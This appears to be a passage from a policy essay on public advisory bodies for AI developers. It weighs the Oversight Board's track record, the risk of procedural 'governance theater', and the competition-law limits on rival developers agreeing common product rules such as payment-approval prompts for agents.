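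Developers can drop a voluntary duty when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, according to the Board's founding member, Anthropic largely removed a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". A duty to reply is easier to keep because it doesn't slow any product down, but developers should still put it in a contract with the shared body for a fixed number of years.

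### Procedure without substance

A company could answer every recommendation on time and still change nothing important. Kettemann and Fertmann consider this the main risk of social media councils, which companies may use as "fig leaves" to hide abuses. Frazier calls AI oversight arrangements "governance theater" when their incentives don't match their purpose. The example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission but whose trustees serve terms of only one year.

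Critics of the Oversight Board also complain that it is slow and decides a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives. Klonick thinks the second complaint is misplaced, since a few well-chosen cases can expose a fault that affects many users. This is a good defence if the company then fixes the fault, but the company may refuse the Board's recommendations.

Yoshino shared the critics' worry before joining the Board, and did not want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta". His reply to them rests partly on a case in which the Board ordered Meta to remove a video of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, appearing to threaten his opponents. Meta complied, even though it had disagreed and the government could have blocked Facebook in response. Yoshino also argues that critics should compare the Board with the realistic alternatives, and has seen no evidence that it delayed the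 EU's Digital Services Act or other regulation.

The Cambodian case is strong evidence that the binding rulings are in fact binding. The argument about regulation is weaker, because nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without the Board. "Better than nothing" is also a low standard for a developer or government deciding what to build, because the same money could fund a regulator or a panel that is free to choose its own subjects.

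A public input body could help readers judge whether it has any substance by publishing the questions that sponsors asked it to drop and reporting separately on recommendations that would cost a developer money. Separate reporting would show, for example, if six developers had accepted every change to the wording of a notice but rejected every limit on a profitable feature. An overall adoption rate of 75 per cent could conceal that pattern.

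### When rivals agree on product behaviour

Critics of an advisory body might prefer all six developers to promise to follow its answers, which would give the public more influence but could break competition law. Kettemann and Fertmann warned in 2021 that national antitrust law might restrict industry-wide councils, because rivals would be cooperating on their product policies.

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals from making agreements, written or unwritten, that unduly restrict competition. Agreements on prices carry the most legal risk. Agreements on product standards are often legal, but the parties may have to show that the benefits justify the loss of competition.

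Suppose six developers agree that their agents will always ask before paying, so that none of them loses customers to a faster rival. Customers who wanted a faster agent can then no longer buy one, which is the kind of harm that competition law exists to prevent. The developers would reply that the rule prevents wrong purchases, but that might not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because price competition endangered public safety. The case doesn't settle the question, because a rule on approval screens is very different from a ban on bidding, but it shows that safety is not an automatic defence.

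Rivals can also face a competition case without signing anything. Similar opinions are not by themselves an agreement, but companies that meet in a shared body and then announce the same rule may have to persuade a court that they decided separately. Defending such a case costs money, and a company's lawyers may advise it to stay out of the body. A shared body should therefore ask competition regulators to comment on its rules before it starts work.

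It is safer for the body to publish advice that each developer answers separately. An independent convener writes the questions and releases the findings to everyone at the same time, including companies that did not pay. Each developer then decides what to do without discussing its plans with the others, and publishes its reply. If four of six developers adopt the same rule, an innocent explanation is that they read the same public evidence and found it convincing. The other two remain free to sell a different product.

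A convener can become a channel for an agreement between companies that never meet, so it should not show one developer's draft reply to another or make membership depend on adopting the findings. Sponsors' meetings should deal with the budget, not product plans. All the replies should appear on the same day, because if they came out one by one, a developer could use its reply to signal what it wanted the others to do.

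The most dangerous reply would be a conditional one, such as "we will adopt this rule if at least four competitors do", because legally it looks very much like an offer to make an agreement. The promise is economically attractive because it protects a careful developer from losing customers to a careless one. It gives rivals the same kind of assurance that Landemore and Tang want an assembly to provide for a slowdown.

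Developers that reply separately therefore lose part of the benefit of a common answer. A developer that expects to lose 5 per cent of its customers may decline a rule that it would willingly follow if everyone else did. It may be able to reduce this loss by advertising that it accepted the public's advice and its rivals did not. Where that is not enough, a legislature or regulator can make the rule compulsory for all developers. They would then be obeying a law instead of an agreement among themselves, and the panel's published findings could help lawmakers decide what the rule should be.
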